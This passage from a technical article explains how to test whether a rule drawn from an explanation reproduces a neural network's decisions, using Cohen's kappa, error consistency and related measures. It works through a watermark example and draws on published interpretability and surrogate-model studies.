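Linear and quadratic weights make no difference to a yes-or-no decision, because all disagreements are the same size. But someone who considers missed flags worse than false ones can give them different weights. In the extreme case, only one kind of mismatch counts:

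| | Ordinary kappa | Only missed flags count | Only false flags count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Central watermark | 0.49 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Any text | 0.49 | 1 | 0.32 |

The two weighted values distinguish the three rules, which ordinary kappa can't do. Researchers should choose the weights in advance, because anyone who chose them afterwards could give either of the two new rules a perfect score. Artstein and Poesio add that weighting makes it harder to decide what level of agreement is sufficient, because the answer depends on the weights. Reporting the unweighted value as well lets readers see how much the weights contributed.

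### How to read a moderate value

The kappa should first be compared with that of a simple baseline that uses no theory of how the network works. A rule that always answers "no" is too weak a baseline, because its kappa is always 0. A better one might flag every image from one website. If that rule reached 0.45 on the same images, the watermark explanation's 0.49 would add little, but it would be more impressive if the baseline reached only 0.10.

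It is useful to apply the same test to rival explanations, comparing them with each other as well as with the network. The circuits compared in *Explanation Multiplicity* gave matching right-or-wrong results on 60% of examples, but almost entirely because they were equally accurate, not because they were right on the same examples. Two rules with the same kappa could likewise catch different flagged images, and combining them might then work better than using either one alone.

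The tester should then examine the disagreements, keeping the 40 missed images separate from the 60 false flags. A feature shared by many of the missed images suggests an "or" clause, and one shared by many of the false flags suggests an "and" clause. The tester should also check how common the feature is elsewhere, because a caption on half of the missed images means little if half of all images have one.

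Reidsma and Carletta suggest a statistical test for patterns in disagreement, which looks for an association between two raters' labels on only the items where they disagree. This doesn't work for yes-or-no decisions, because when the rule and the network disagree, one answer determines the other. With more classes, the test can reveal specific confusions if it accounts for the fact that the two labels can't match.

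Calculating results separately for each class can also help. Bakeman's program gives each category its own kappa by treating all the others as "no". *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (2026) compares a fitted model's scores with a network's for three possible actions. On one task, the average correlation was 0.998 for two of the actions but 0.956 for the third. According to the paper, an overall agreement rate can hide this kind of difference.

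If the disagreements suggest a new clause, such as "or a caption", the tester should measure its effect on fresh images. Suppose the clause makes the watermark rule flag 30 more images in another set of 1,000 with the same counts as before. If the network flags 25 of the 30, kappa rises from 0.49 to 0.64. If captions don't affect the network's decisions, it will flag only one or two of them, and kappa will fall to about 0.42.

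The break-even point is nine images out of 30. In general, a new clause raises kappa if the share of its added flags that match the network's is greater than

b + κ(1 − 2b) / 2

where b is the network's base rate and κ is the rule's kappa before the change. For the watermark rule this is about 30%, so a clause can improve kappa even when most of the flags it adds are wrong. An "and" clause works in reverse and raises kappa if fewer than 30% of the flags it removes were correct.

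An improvement on fresh images shows that the clause helps to predict the network's decisions, but not why it helps. If the network responds partly to watermarks and partly to captions, the watermark rule is a partly correct account of its decisions. But suppose the network ignores watermarks and flags images with a plain white background. Stock-photo agencies often use both white backgrounds and watermarks, so 60 of the 100 images with white backgrounds also have watermarks, as do 60 other images. Both cases give the same table of counts and therefore the same kappa, 0.49.

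Huang and colleagues found a similar gap between prediction and explanation when language models proposed formulas for scientific data. In 9,279 pairs of formulas for the same problem, the formula that fitted new data better was also more scientifically valid 53.6% of the time, counting ties in validity as half. That is little better than chance. In one nuclear-physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

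Collecting more images of the same kind would narrow the interval around 0.49 but would not distinguish between the two explanations. That would require a test of whether the network's decision changes when the watermark is removed and the background is left alone.

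## Testing whether a rule drawn from an explanation reproduces the decisions

Most of the choices in a fair test come before anyone calculates kappa. For the watermark explanation, the whole procedure has six steps:

1. Write the explanation down as a claim about which images the network flags.
2. Turn the claim into a rule, and settle its cutoffs on one set of images.
3. Run the rule and the network on a second set of images that played no part in steps 1 and 2.
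4. Calculate kappa and its confidence interval from the four counts.
5. Compare the rule with a constant rule and with a rule from a rival explanation.
6. Change the feature that the rule names, and see whether the network's decisions follow.

### Fixing the rule in advance

Writing the claim down before computing kappa stops its author from adjusting it to fit the result. A kappa of 0.49 counts against the claim that the network flags an image if and only if it has a watermark, but it would look like support for the looser claim that the network responds to watermarks. The author should also decide in advance how high kappa must be to support the claim.

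Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, took this precaution further. They planted a flaw in 24 of 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes, then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to explain all 32. They set the judging rules before the first run and had a program apply them to every answer, so nobody could relax the standard after reading a persuasive explanation.

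Even a precise claim leaves the tester to decide details such as how large a watermark must be and whether a faint logo counts. The tester can try several versions of the rule if they then measure kappa on images that weren't used to choose among them. Suppose someone tries 50 rules on 100 images. The network flags 10 of the images, and each rule flags 12 at random. The chance that at least one rule will have a kappa of about 0.29 or higher is about 58%. On new images, that rule's kappa would be zero on average.

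Fitted rules show the same drop on real data. In *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024) fitted sets of if-then rules to the decisions of three types of complex model on 30 datasets. With one rule-extraction method, the mean kappa between the rules and the support vector machines was 1.00 on the training data and 0.83 on the test data.

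### Comparing the rule with rivals

Comparing against the constant rule guards against mistaking high raw agreement for evidence. Kappa already corrects for this, so the comparison with the rival explanation is harder to pass.

Suppose again that the network really flags images with white backgrounds, 60 of which also have watermarks. A white-background rule would then have a kappa of 1. The white-background and watermark rules disagree on 100 images, 40 with only a white background and 60 with only a watermark. The network matches the white-background rule on all of them. Checking only the images on which two rules disagree is often the quickest way to choose between them.

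A rival rule helps only if someone thinks of it, though. Also, if every image with a white background had a watermark and no other image did, the background rule and the watermark rule would give identical answers.

### Changing the named feature

The last step deals with both problems because the tester changes only the watermark. In the simplest version, the tester erases the watermark from the 60 images that both the network and the rule flagged. Most of the network's flags should disappear if watermarks caused them, but all 60 should remain if white backgrounds did.

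Kappa can't help interpret this result, because once the watermarks are erased the rule gives "no" for every image, and kappa is then 0 whatever the network decides. The tester should count changed decisions instead. A control edit is also necessary, because erasing anything can leave a smudge that affects the network. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) compared each deletion with an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image. If 45 of the 60 images lost their flags when the watermark was erased and 5 lost them after the control edit, the watermark itself would explain about 40 of the lost flags.

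Kappa becomes useful again if a coin toss decides which images have the feature. The tester takes 1,000 images without watermarks and pastes one onto a random half. The rule now flags exactly half of the images, so chance agreement is 0.50 however often the network flags anything, and the formula reduces to

κ = share flagged with a watermark − share flagged without one

If the network flags 240 of the 500 images with a pasted watermark and 40 of the other 500, kappa is 0.48 − 0.08, or 0.40. This is also the average effect of a watermark on the probability of a flag. White backgrounds should be about equally common in the two halves, so a network that responded only to backgrounds would have a kappa near zero on these images, even if the watermark rule had a kappa of 0.49 on natural images.

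The 0.40 and the 0.49 are not directly comparable, because watermarks are much more common in the edited set. A pasted watermark may also look different from a real one. Pasting a plain patch of the same size onto a third group of images would show how much of the effect comes from covering part of the picture.

### How studies of surrogate models measure fidelity

A surrogate is a simple model that researchers fit to a complex one to explain it. For three decades, studies of surrogates have measured how well the two models' decisions match, but mostly without kappa. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, extracted decision trees from other models and defined fidelity as accuracy relative to the complex model on held-out data. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic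 Metrics*, defined it for classification as the share of matching predictions, which is raw agreement with no correction for chance.

*DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definition in a tool that replaces a complex model with a handful of one-question decision trees. Three such trees matched over 97% of a model's predictions on breast tumour data. The tool's main fidelity plot uses the training data, and a separate view shows test cases. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues concede that such measures may fall short when the classes are imbalanced.

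Some researchers have allowed for this. For tasks with two classes, Bastani and colleagues used the F1 score, which ignores cases where both answers are "no". That mattered in their study of diabetes risk, because only 11.8% of the patients had the disease. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes work that calculates fidelity separately for each class. For the watermark rule, this would give 60% on the images the network flagged and 93.3% on the rest. The review names accuracy and F1 as standard measures, but its examples do not include kappa.

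A surrogate can also gain fidelity by becoming longer. GPT-6 Astra wrote a formula for each of Liu and Yang's stroke models. On average, these formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's simpler formulas. But GPT-6 Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, more than few readers could hold in mind, compared with 42 for the analyst's. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, scored five ways of extracting rules from neural networks on fidelity and seven other measures. No method was consistently the best across 15 datasets.

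### Studies that compare a model and a rule with kappa

Few published studies calculate kappa between a trained model and a rule. Kozielski and colleagues describe the practice as less common than comparing the errors of the two. In their results, rules fitted to the models' decisions had mean test kappas between 0.82 and 0.84 across all extraction methods and all three model types. Some rules fitted to the true labels instead did just as well, with one set reaching 0.84 for random forests. This suggests that part of the agreement came from the rules and the models both being right.

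Biloš and colleagues come closest to the full six-step test. They studied networks that fill in missing labels in a table using the rows that already have labels. They proposed that one network, TabPFNv2, takes a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the ninth layer's attention to each row. They proposed that another, TabICLv2, averages the rows of each class and picks the class whose average is nearest.

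A rule must meet four conditions to be accepted. Its probabilities must correlate with the network's at 0.85 or more, so matching the final answers is not enough. Its accuracy must be within three percentage points of the network's. The kappa threshold of 0.8 excludes a rule that is right as often as the network but on different cases. The rule must also survive an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network it names, which excludes a rule that matches the network's answers when those answers depend on other parts.

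The vote rule passed on 40 of 49 datasets and the averaging rule on 43. An appendix gives the same counts for the first two conditions alone, so the counts are weak evidence of how often kappa decided the outcome. The intervention gave clearer evidence. When the researchers spread TabPFNv2's ninth-layer attention evenly over all rows, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about the same as always choosing the most common class. When they tried each rule on the other network, as a rival, accuracy fell by 33 points in one case and 40 in the other.

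Both rules use numbers from inside the network, such as its attention weights, so they test how the network gets from those numbers to an answer. A watermark rule instead tests whether a visible feature of the image predicts the answer.

### People's choices and simple strategies

Kappa can also compare a simple rule with people. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tests whether synthetic images that strongly activate one unit of an image network help people understand that unit. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and guessed which copy would activate the unit more. They were right 60% of the time without help and about 67% with the synthetic images. Ordinary photographs that activated the unit helped about as much.

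Simple strategies came close to these scores. For example, choosing the copy in which the square covered the part with less contrast was right 63% of the time. But accuracy can't show whether people used such a strategy, because two strategies can be equally accurate but right about different photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore calculated kappa between participants' choices and those of several baselines. Agreement was highest with a saliency baseline, which keeps visible whatever people are most likely to look at, and lowest with a baseline that keeps the centre visible.

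The average kappas were all about 0.40 or lower. When people choose each of two options about equally often, a kappa of 0.40 means agreement on roughly 70% of choices, so even saliency only partly described the participants' choices. The baseline that best matched people was not the most accurate one, which again shows the difference between fidelity and accuracy. Each participant answered only 18 of the main questions, and a kappa from 18 answers has a standard error of more than 0.2, so only the averages are very informative.

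### A model's decision and its stated reasons

In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer the same question in two ways. An added classifier outputs a probability, and the model separately writes a rationale followed by a label. Two of the three tasks were to predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient would die within 30 or 90 days. The third was to judge whether a research abstract supported a clinical claim.

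The researchers calculated one kappa between the classifier's decision and the written label. They calculated another using the label that a second language model inferred from the rationale alone.

| | Classifier and written label | Written label and rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Support for a claim | 0.87 | 0.89 |

For the two mortality tasks, the table shows that the rationale matches the label the model writes immediately after it, but that label matches the classifier's decision much less well. Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations align closely with the actual classification is therefore too broad for these tasks. A doctor who acted on the classifier's probability and read the rationale as the reason for it would sometimes read an argument for the opposite answer.

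The researchers note that the first kappa depends on the cutoff that turns a probability into a decision. The classifier tended to give higher probabilities to the patients whose written label was "death", but even a good ranking can leave many mismatches when one label is rare. When the researchers chose the cutoff with the highest kappa on separate development data, the two mortality values on the test data changed only to 0.62 and 0.60, so the cutoff explains little of the disagreement.

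### Easy and difficult inputs

A rule's score also depends on which inputs the tester chooses. Tredowicz and colleagues describe an image network's decision about one class, such as "beagle", with a short scorecard. A program uses the network's internal features to mark recurring regions. Each type of region earns points if it covers enough of the image, and the card gives "beagle" if the total is high enough. On one card, the top of the head earns 5 points, and the paws, muzzle, ears and back earn 2 each. The image needs 6 points in total.

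Across twenty randomly chosen classes, the cards had a balanced fidelity of 98.4%. Balanced fidelity is the average of the card's agreement rate on the network's yes decisions and its agreement rate on the network's no decisions. If the network made equal numbers of yes and no decisions, this would correspond to a kappa of 0.97.

Most of the network's "no" decisions were easy to match, however, because they came from random photographs. Roughly 120 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the collection that the study used, are breeds of dog. A rule that answered "beagle" for any dog would therefore match nearly all of the network's "yes" decisions and about 88% of its "no" decisions, for a balanced fidelity of about 94%.

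The results were much worse on look-alikes. Before making a card, the method trains a more flexible model to imitate the network. When the images that the network rejected came only from the five classes closest to the target in its final layer, the flexible model's balanced fidelity was 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses. The flexible model rejected only 34% of the beagle look-alikes that the network rejected, and the finished card rejected 16%. Even if the card accepted every image that the network called a beagle, its balanced fidelity on this set would be 58%, and its kappa on a balanced set would be 0.16.

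The same card has a kappa of about 0.97 or 0.16, depending on what the beagles are compared with. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) therefore defines fidelity only relative to a stated distribution of inputs. A random sample of the images the network receives in use shows how well the rule will predict its decisions on them. A set of look-alikes shows whether the rule has captured what separates the class from its neighbours, as an explanation of "beagle" should. For the watermark rule, the look-alikes could include images with signatures, captions and logos that are easy to mistake for watermarks. A tester who reports both kappas should choose the look-alikes before running the rule.

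### Matching decisions for different reasons

In the study by Biloš and colleagues, TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 gave the same label 93.4% of the time, averaged over 49 datasets, although the interventions indicate that the two networks reach their answers differently. TabPFNv2 agreed with its own vote rule only 87.4% of the time. If matching decisions were enough to explain a model, TabICLv2 would be a better account of TabPFNv2 than the vote rule is. These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier claim by Bastani and colleagues that a surrogate "mirrors the computation" of the complex model as long as it is a good approximation.

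Fitted rules can also match a model's decisions while using features other than those most important to the model. Kozielski and colleagues compared the features in each rule with the same number of the model's most important features, and divided the number in common by the number that appeared in at least one of the two lists. The average overlap was between 0.18 and 0.25, even though kappa was above 0.8. When they made the fitting procedure try the model's important features first, the overlap rose to between 0.68 and 0.76, but kappa tended to fall. Choosing between the two kinds of rules by kappa alone would therefore usually have favored the rules with less overlap.

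Low overlap doesn't always mean a rule is wrong about the model. If two features carry nearly the same information, a list of the most important features may include either one. But to predict what will happen when one of them changes, a person needs to know which one the model uses.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found a similar gap between language models. They gave eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how much more probable each model made one answer than the other. They then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how far the answer moved. For the median pair of models, one model's answers accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, while the effects of deleting sentences in one model accounted for 45% of the variation in those effects in the other.

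Two models can therefore give similar answers while depending on different sentences. The gap was smaller once Chlenski and colleagues took the true answer into account, and it could reverse when both models were right, so its size depends on how one measures it. The models' attention patterns were very similar, but they were almost no help in predicting which deletions would change another model's answer.

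Replacing all the regions that count toward a class changed the network's decision about 70 percentage points more often than the control edit did, so the regions clearly matter. But when deleting a single type of region flipped the network's decision, the flexible model's decision also flipped only 2–4% of the time, and the scorecards rarely did better. One published example suggests why. A beagle earned 11 points and needed 6, so the card would still accept it after losing any one region, even the top of the head, which was worth 5 points. A card's total can be right for ordinary photographs and still misrepresent how much the network depends on each part.

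A good surrogate also doesn't guarantee that the statements that come with it are true, so each claim about a model needs its own test. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the problems that GPT-6 Astra reported in the stroke models, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real problems that were smaller than the threshold, but in 15% of all the checkable reports, the researchers could not find the problem in the model. The language model made these errors even though it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

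### When nobody follows the rule

Sometimes a match is not evidence about the explanation, because whoever was given the explanation ignored it. Researchers often judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict a model's outputs, and they now use language models as the predictors. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that these predictors could score above 0.7 on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly.

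The original model had got half of the test cases wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would have scored 0.5. To reach 0.7, the actual simulator had to match at least 40% of the model's errors. It may have done so because the same texts were difficult for both.

Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" also meant that an "explanation" that only revealed which name belonged to which label beat all the real methods. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a leak as a baseline and using extra cases that the model got wrong.

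After studying an *AtomEx* scorecard and six solved examples, participants correctly predicted the network's answer for 60.4% of new photographs. When the card was wrong about the network, they matched the network only 30% of the time, so they were mostly following the card. Their low score is therefore better evidence of how well the cards work as rules a person can apply than a simulator's high score would be.

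A tester can prevent the shortcut by having the images checked for watermarks by someone who doesn't know what the network does or why the check is needed. That person should record only whether each image has a watermark. Someone who knows that the network screens stock photographs might see a watermark in every image that looks like a stock photograph.

### What a failed test still shows

Matching decisions can't establish a mechanism, but mismatches count against any explanation presented as complete. If the network flags an image exactly when it has a watermark, a procedure that detects watermarks must agree with the network on every image. The 100 mismatches in the worked example contradict that explanation, and the tester can find them without access to the network's internal workings.

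A defender of the explanation can reply that the detector made mistakes, which is easy to check by looking at the images. Suppose 25 of the 40 images that the rule missed have a faint watermark, and 25 of its 60 false flags have none. Correcting those leaves 50 mismatches and raises kappa from 0.49 to 0.74. The tester must recheck the 900 matches just as carefully, because correcting only the mismatches can never lower kappa. If the other 50 mismatches remain after this check, the explanation is still false as a complete account of the model's decisions.

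The weaker claim that watermarks make a flag more likely is compatible with a kappa of 0.49, or even 0.10, and the coin-toss experiment is the proper test of it. If pasting a watermark raises the share of flagged images from 8% to 48%, the network responds to watermarks, and the unexplained flags are a reason to look for other things it responds to. If pasting a watermark does not change the share, a high kappa on natural images probably came from something that usually accompanies watermarks.

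## Agreement that arises because both are right

A network and a rule can agree on most inputs because both are usually right. Suppose the network is meant to flag stock photographs, which make up half of a set of 1,000 test images. It correctly classifies 90% of the stock photographs and 90% of the other images. A watermark rule does the same, but its mistakes are independent of the network's.

| | Both yes | Network only | Rule only | Neither |
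|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock photographs | 405 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| Other images | 5 | 45 | 45 | 405 |
| All images | 410 | 90 | 90 | 410 |

Raw agreement is 82%, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.64, as in Gwet's calculation for two raters who are each right 90% of the time. All of that 0.64 arises because the network and the rule both usually match the true label. Among the stock photographs, the network flags 90% of the images that the rule flags (405 of 450) and 90% of those that it doesn't (45 of 50). Someone who already knew which images were stock photographs would learn nothing more about the network's decisions from the rule.

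Ordinary kappa doesn't remove the agreement that comes from the model and the proxy rule both being right, because its chance term depends only on how often each gives a "yes". *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) lists Cohen's kappa among the measures that do not adjust for accuracy.

The same thing could explain the watermark rule's kappa of 0.49. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 images in that example are stock photographs. The network flags 90 of them and 10 of the other 900 images, while the rule flags 66 of them and 54 of the others. If their flags are independent within each group, they will share on average 59.4 flags on stock photographs and 0.6 on other images, for a total of 60, the number in the original table.

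### Error consistency

*Error consistency* is kappa computed on whether each system was right or wrong, instead of on its decisions. If the two accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong. On a yes-or-no task this equals raw agreement, because two wrong answers to the same question must match. Only the expected agreement changes, rising in the balanced example from 0.50 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This equals the observed agreement, so error consistency is 0. If the rule had made its 100 mistakes on the same images as the network, error consistency would be 1.

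Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to compare image networks with people. They took the idea from David Green, who argued in 1964 that a model of perception should predict people's responses to individual stimuli as well as their averages. They tested 16 standard networks, mostly on altered images such as line drawings and silhouettes, because the measure needs errors to compare.

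On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the average error consistency was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, also scored 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with ResNet-50.

Geirhos and colleagues describe similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. Two sorting programs, for example, can always give the same output while following different steps. The claim of necessity is weaker for people, because two people with the same strategy may still make unrelated slips. A fixed rule and a network that always repeats its decisions have no such random variation, so if the rule fully describes the network and the network makes any errors, error consistency must be 1.

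*Anatomy of a failure* reports a fairly high Cohen's kappa of 0.62 between the predictions of two versions of a network that finds tumours in infrared images of tissue. The first version was trained on full images, and the second was retrained on images with all spatial detail removed. Test accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The two versions could have reached that accuracy by making different mistakes, but their predictions matched on 84% of test images. Each version was right on roughly 76% of the images, so expected agreement is about 0.64 and error consistency would be about 0.56. The network trained on full images therefore behaved much like one given only the average spectrum.

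### Few errors and unequal accuracy

Error consistency is 0 when one system is perfectly accurate and the other makes any errors, and it is undefined when both are perfect. If a network classifies every image correctly, its decisions are identical to the true labels, so no calculation on those images can distinguish a rule that follows the network from one that follows the labels.

Unequal accuracies also limit error consistency. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* shows that if the accuracies differ by d, it can't exceed

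(1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

When the two accuracies differ by 20 percentage points, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.62 on error consistency. The true limit is often lower, because the formula's value can be reached only when one accuracy is as far above 50% as the other is below it. In the example with 100 stock photographs, the network is right on 98% of images and the rule on 91.2%. The formula gives a limit of 0.86, but the true limit for those accuracies is 0.35.

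Early studies often reported error consistency without confidence intervals. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, used the bootstrap to compute them for a benchmark of 52 networks. People still agreed with each other more than they did with the networks, but every network's 95% interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. In simulations with a true value of 0.5, the interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images.

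Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 images and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. This is awkward when testing a proxy rule because many networks are more accurate than that on ordinary images. The tester can use harder images, but the result will then describe the network's behaviour on hard images.

The same paper offers a way to interpret error consistency. Suppose two systems are equally accurate, and the second copies the first's verdict on some share of inputs and is otherwise right or wrong at random. Error consistency then equals the share copied. Other processes could produce the same value, though, so the value alone can't show that copying occurred.

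### Kappa within each true class

A simpler way to remove shared correctness is to split the images by their true label and calculate ordinary kappa in each group. Every image in a group has the same true label, so the label can't produce agreement within the group. In the balanced example, kappa is 0 for both stock photographs and other images.

The split also removes an effect that error consistency leaves in. In the example with 100 stock photographs, the network and the rule decide independently within each group, so both kappas should be about 0, but error consistency is 0.04. The network and the rule both make more mistakes on stock photographs (10% and 34%) than on other images (1% and 6%), so their mistakes coincide more often than the formula predicts.

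Error consistency can be well above 0 even for a rule that ignores the image. Suppose a network flags 450 of 500 stock photographs and 200 of 500 other images, so its accuracy is 75%. A rule that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 50%. Both are right about 450 images and both are wrong about 200, so they agree on 65%. The agreement expected from their accuracies is 50%, which gives an error consistency of 0.30. Ordinary kappa is 0 for this rule, both overall and within each group. Error consistency therefore shouldn't replace ordinary kappa as a check for constant rules.

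Splitting the images by true label requires labels that an ordinary fidelity test doesn't need, and it leaves fewer images in each group. If the network is accurate, it also makes the same decision on most images in a group, so the difficulties with rare decisions arise again within each group.

A value above zero within a group doesn't prove that the network and the rule use the same feature. Blurred images, for example, might cause both to make mistakes for different reasons.

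A value of zero can be misleading too. Suppose a network relies on watermarks but misses the faint ones, and in the test set every stock photograph has a watermark and no other image does. The watermark rule is then perfectly accurate and gives the same answer for every image in a group, so both error consistency and the kappas within groups are 0, even though the network relies on watermarks. The tester needs images on which the watermark and the true label differ, such as stock photographs without watermarks or ordinary photographs with watermarks pasted on.

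### Cutoffs and shared preferences

Kappa also depends on where each system sets its cutoff. In signal detection theory, a standard account of perceptual decisions, an observer turns each input into a score and says "yes" if the score is high enough. Kappa compares only the resulting answers. Suppose the network's scores and the rule's have a correlation of 0.5 and both follow bell curves. Moving the cutoffs changes kappa even though the scores stay the same:

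| Network says "yes" | Rule says "yes" | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.14 |

The decision-variable-correlation paper compares systems' scores instead of their decisions. For each pair of object categories, its researchers found the combination of a network's internal activations that best separated the two. They used it to score each image, then correlated two systems' scores within each category. Because the true label is constant within a category, this also removes agreement that comes from both systems being right.

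They did the same with recordings of neurons in two monkeys. The average correlation was 0.57 between the monkeys and 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 networks. The first figure comes from only two animals, so it is only a rough guide to how similar monkeys are in general.

Another problem is that shared preferences raise error consistency by making both systems right about the favoured classes and wrong about the others, as with the "always yes" rule. When the researchers gave two observers the same preference for certain classes in a ten-class simulation, kappa rose although the underlying scores were no more closely related.

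This may explain part of the similarity between networks in the study by Geirhos and colleagues. The networks had been trained on 1,000 classes, and the researchers averaged the probabilities of related classes to choose one of 16 broad categories. According to the decision-variable-correlation paper, this averaging made the networks favour some categories. When its researchers instead fitted a new classifier to each network's activations, accuracy on line drawings rose, the preferences weakened and kappa between networks fell significantly.

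Correlating scores requires both the model and the rule to produce them. A watermark rule could use the size of the watermark as a score, but a rule that checks only whether a watermark is present has just two values.

### Different wrong answers

With more than two classes, two systems can give different wrong answers to the same question, and error consistency counts this as a match. Suppose a model and a rule each answer 90% of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, and both are wrong on the same 100 questions but always choose different wrong options. Error consistency is 1, although the rule predicts none of the model's wrong answers.

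Goel and colleagues proposed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to fix this. It has the same form as kappa. Observed agreement is the probability that the two systems would choose the same option if each picked at random according to the probabilities it assigns. For questions with k options, expected agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two systems give to the correct option. Dividing by k − 1 assumes that unrelated systems spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If a rule gives only an answer, that answer gets a probability of 1 and the other options get 0.

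If the model in the example is also treated this way, observed agreement is 0.90, expected agreement is 0.813, and CAPA is 0.46. CAPA would be 1 if the wrong answers matched. For two options and definite answers, CAPA equals error consistency.

Using probabilities keeps near-ties from counting as complete disagreements. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their answers differ but their probabilities are almost identical. But when a model splits its probability between options, its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is below 1. If both give 51% and 49%, their observed agreement is only about 0.50.

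Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. Raw agreement couldn't have shown this, because it tends to rise anyway when both models are right more often.

### Two studies of circuits

*Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026) shows how much of the agreement between two explanations can come from accuracy. It studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. A single tool searched for the circuit that performs the task under 15,840 combinations of settings, all based on published practice, and produced a usable circuit for 7,561 of them.

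The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. On average, two circuits gave the same right-or-wrong verdict on 60% of examples, with a kappa of 0.015. When the study compared circuits of the same size, raw agreement rose with accuracy. Agreement ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 and accuracy from 0.51 to 0.95, while kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047. Two unrelated circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of verdicts by chance.

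The paper uses this result to answer *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026), which had argued that circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation. That study extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models on a copying task, varying how common the words were. In the task, a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to output D.

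The circuits differed, but connections found for only one frequency range also helped on the others. When these connections were added to a shared core, the accuracy gain on the other ranges was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on their own range. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between inputs from different ranges. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time, about as often as for swaps within a range. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two separate rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help on the other.

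In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples, compared with 60% for GPT-2. But the Pythia circuits were also more accurate, at 86% to 96% on average, and unrelated circuits with those accuracies would agree on about 76% to 92% of examples. Error consistency between the Pythia circuits could therefore also be low, so the Pythia and GPT-2 results may not conflict. This comparison is rough because it uses averages.

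The conflict is mainly over what low error consistency means. *Explanation Multiplicity* concludes that its circuits are not functionally interchangeable, which is correct if the aim is to predict which examples a circuit will get right. Low error consistency is weaker evidence that the circuits use different mechanisms. Researchers test a circuit by disabling or altering the rest of the network, which can make two circuits with the same mechanism produce different errors. A third of the GPT-2 circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, so many of their errors may have come from what was missing. This objection is less convincing for the large circuits that were right 95% of the time.

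The swaps and transfer tests are more direct evidence about mechanism, but they cover changes in word frequency and rely mainly on one method of finding circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* varied several other choices, including how to disable the rest of the network and how large a circuit to keep. Both papers could therefore be right about the circuits they studied. Running the transfer tests on the GPT-2 circuits and calculating error consistency for the Pythia circuits would show whether the two papers' results differ.

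## Other measures to report beside kappa

Error consistency requires true labels, which a tester may not have. Several other measures need only the four counts that kappa uses. As before, a is the number of images that both the network and the rule flag (60 for the watermark rule), b the number that only the network flags (40), c the number that only the rule flags (60), and d the number that neither flags (840).

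### Agreement on each decision

Cicchetti and Feinstein, who described kappa's paradoxes, suggested reporting agreement separately for each decision:

agreement on "yes" = 2a / (2a + b + c)

agreement on "no" = 2d / (2d + b + c)

The watermark rule has a positive agreement of 120/220, or 0.55, and a negative agreement of 1,680/1,780, or 0.94. For "always no", the values are 0 and 0.95. The two rules have the same raw agreement, but only the watermark rule ever agrees with the network on a flag.

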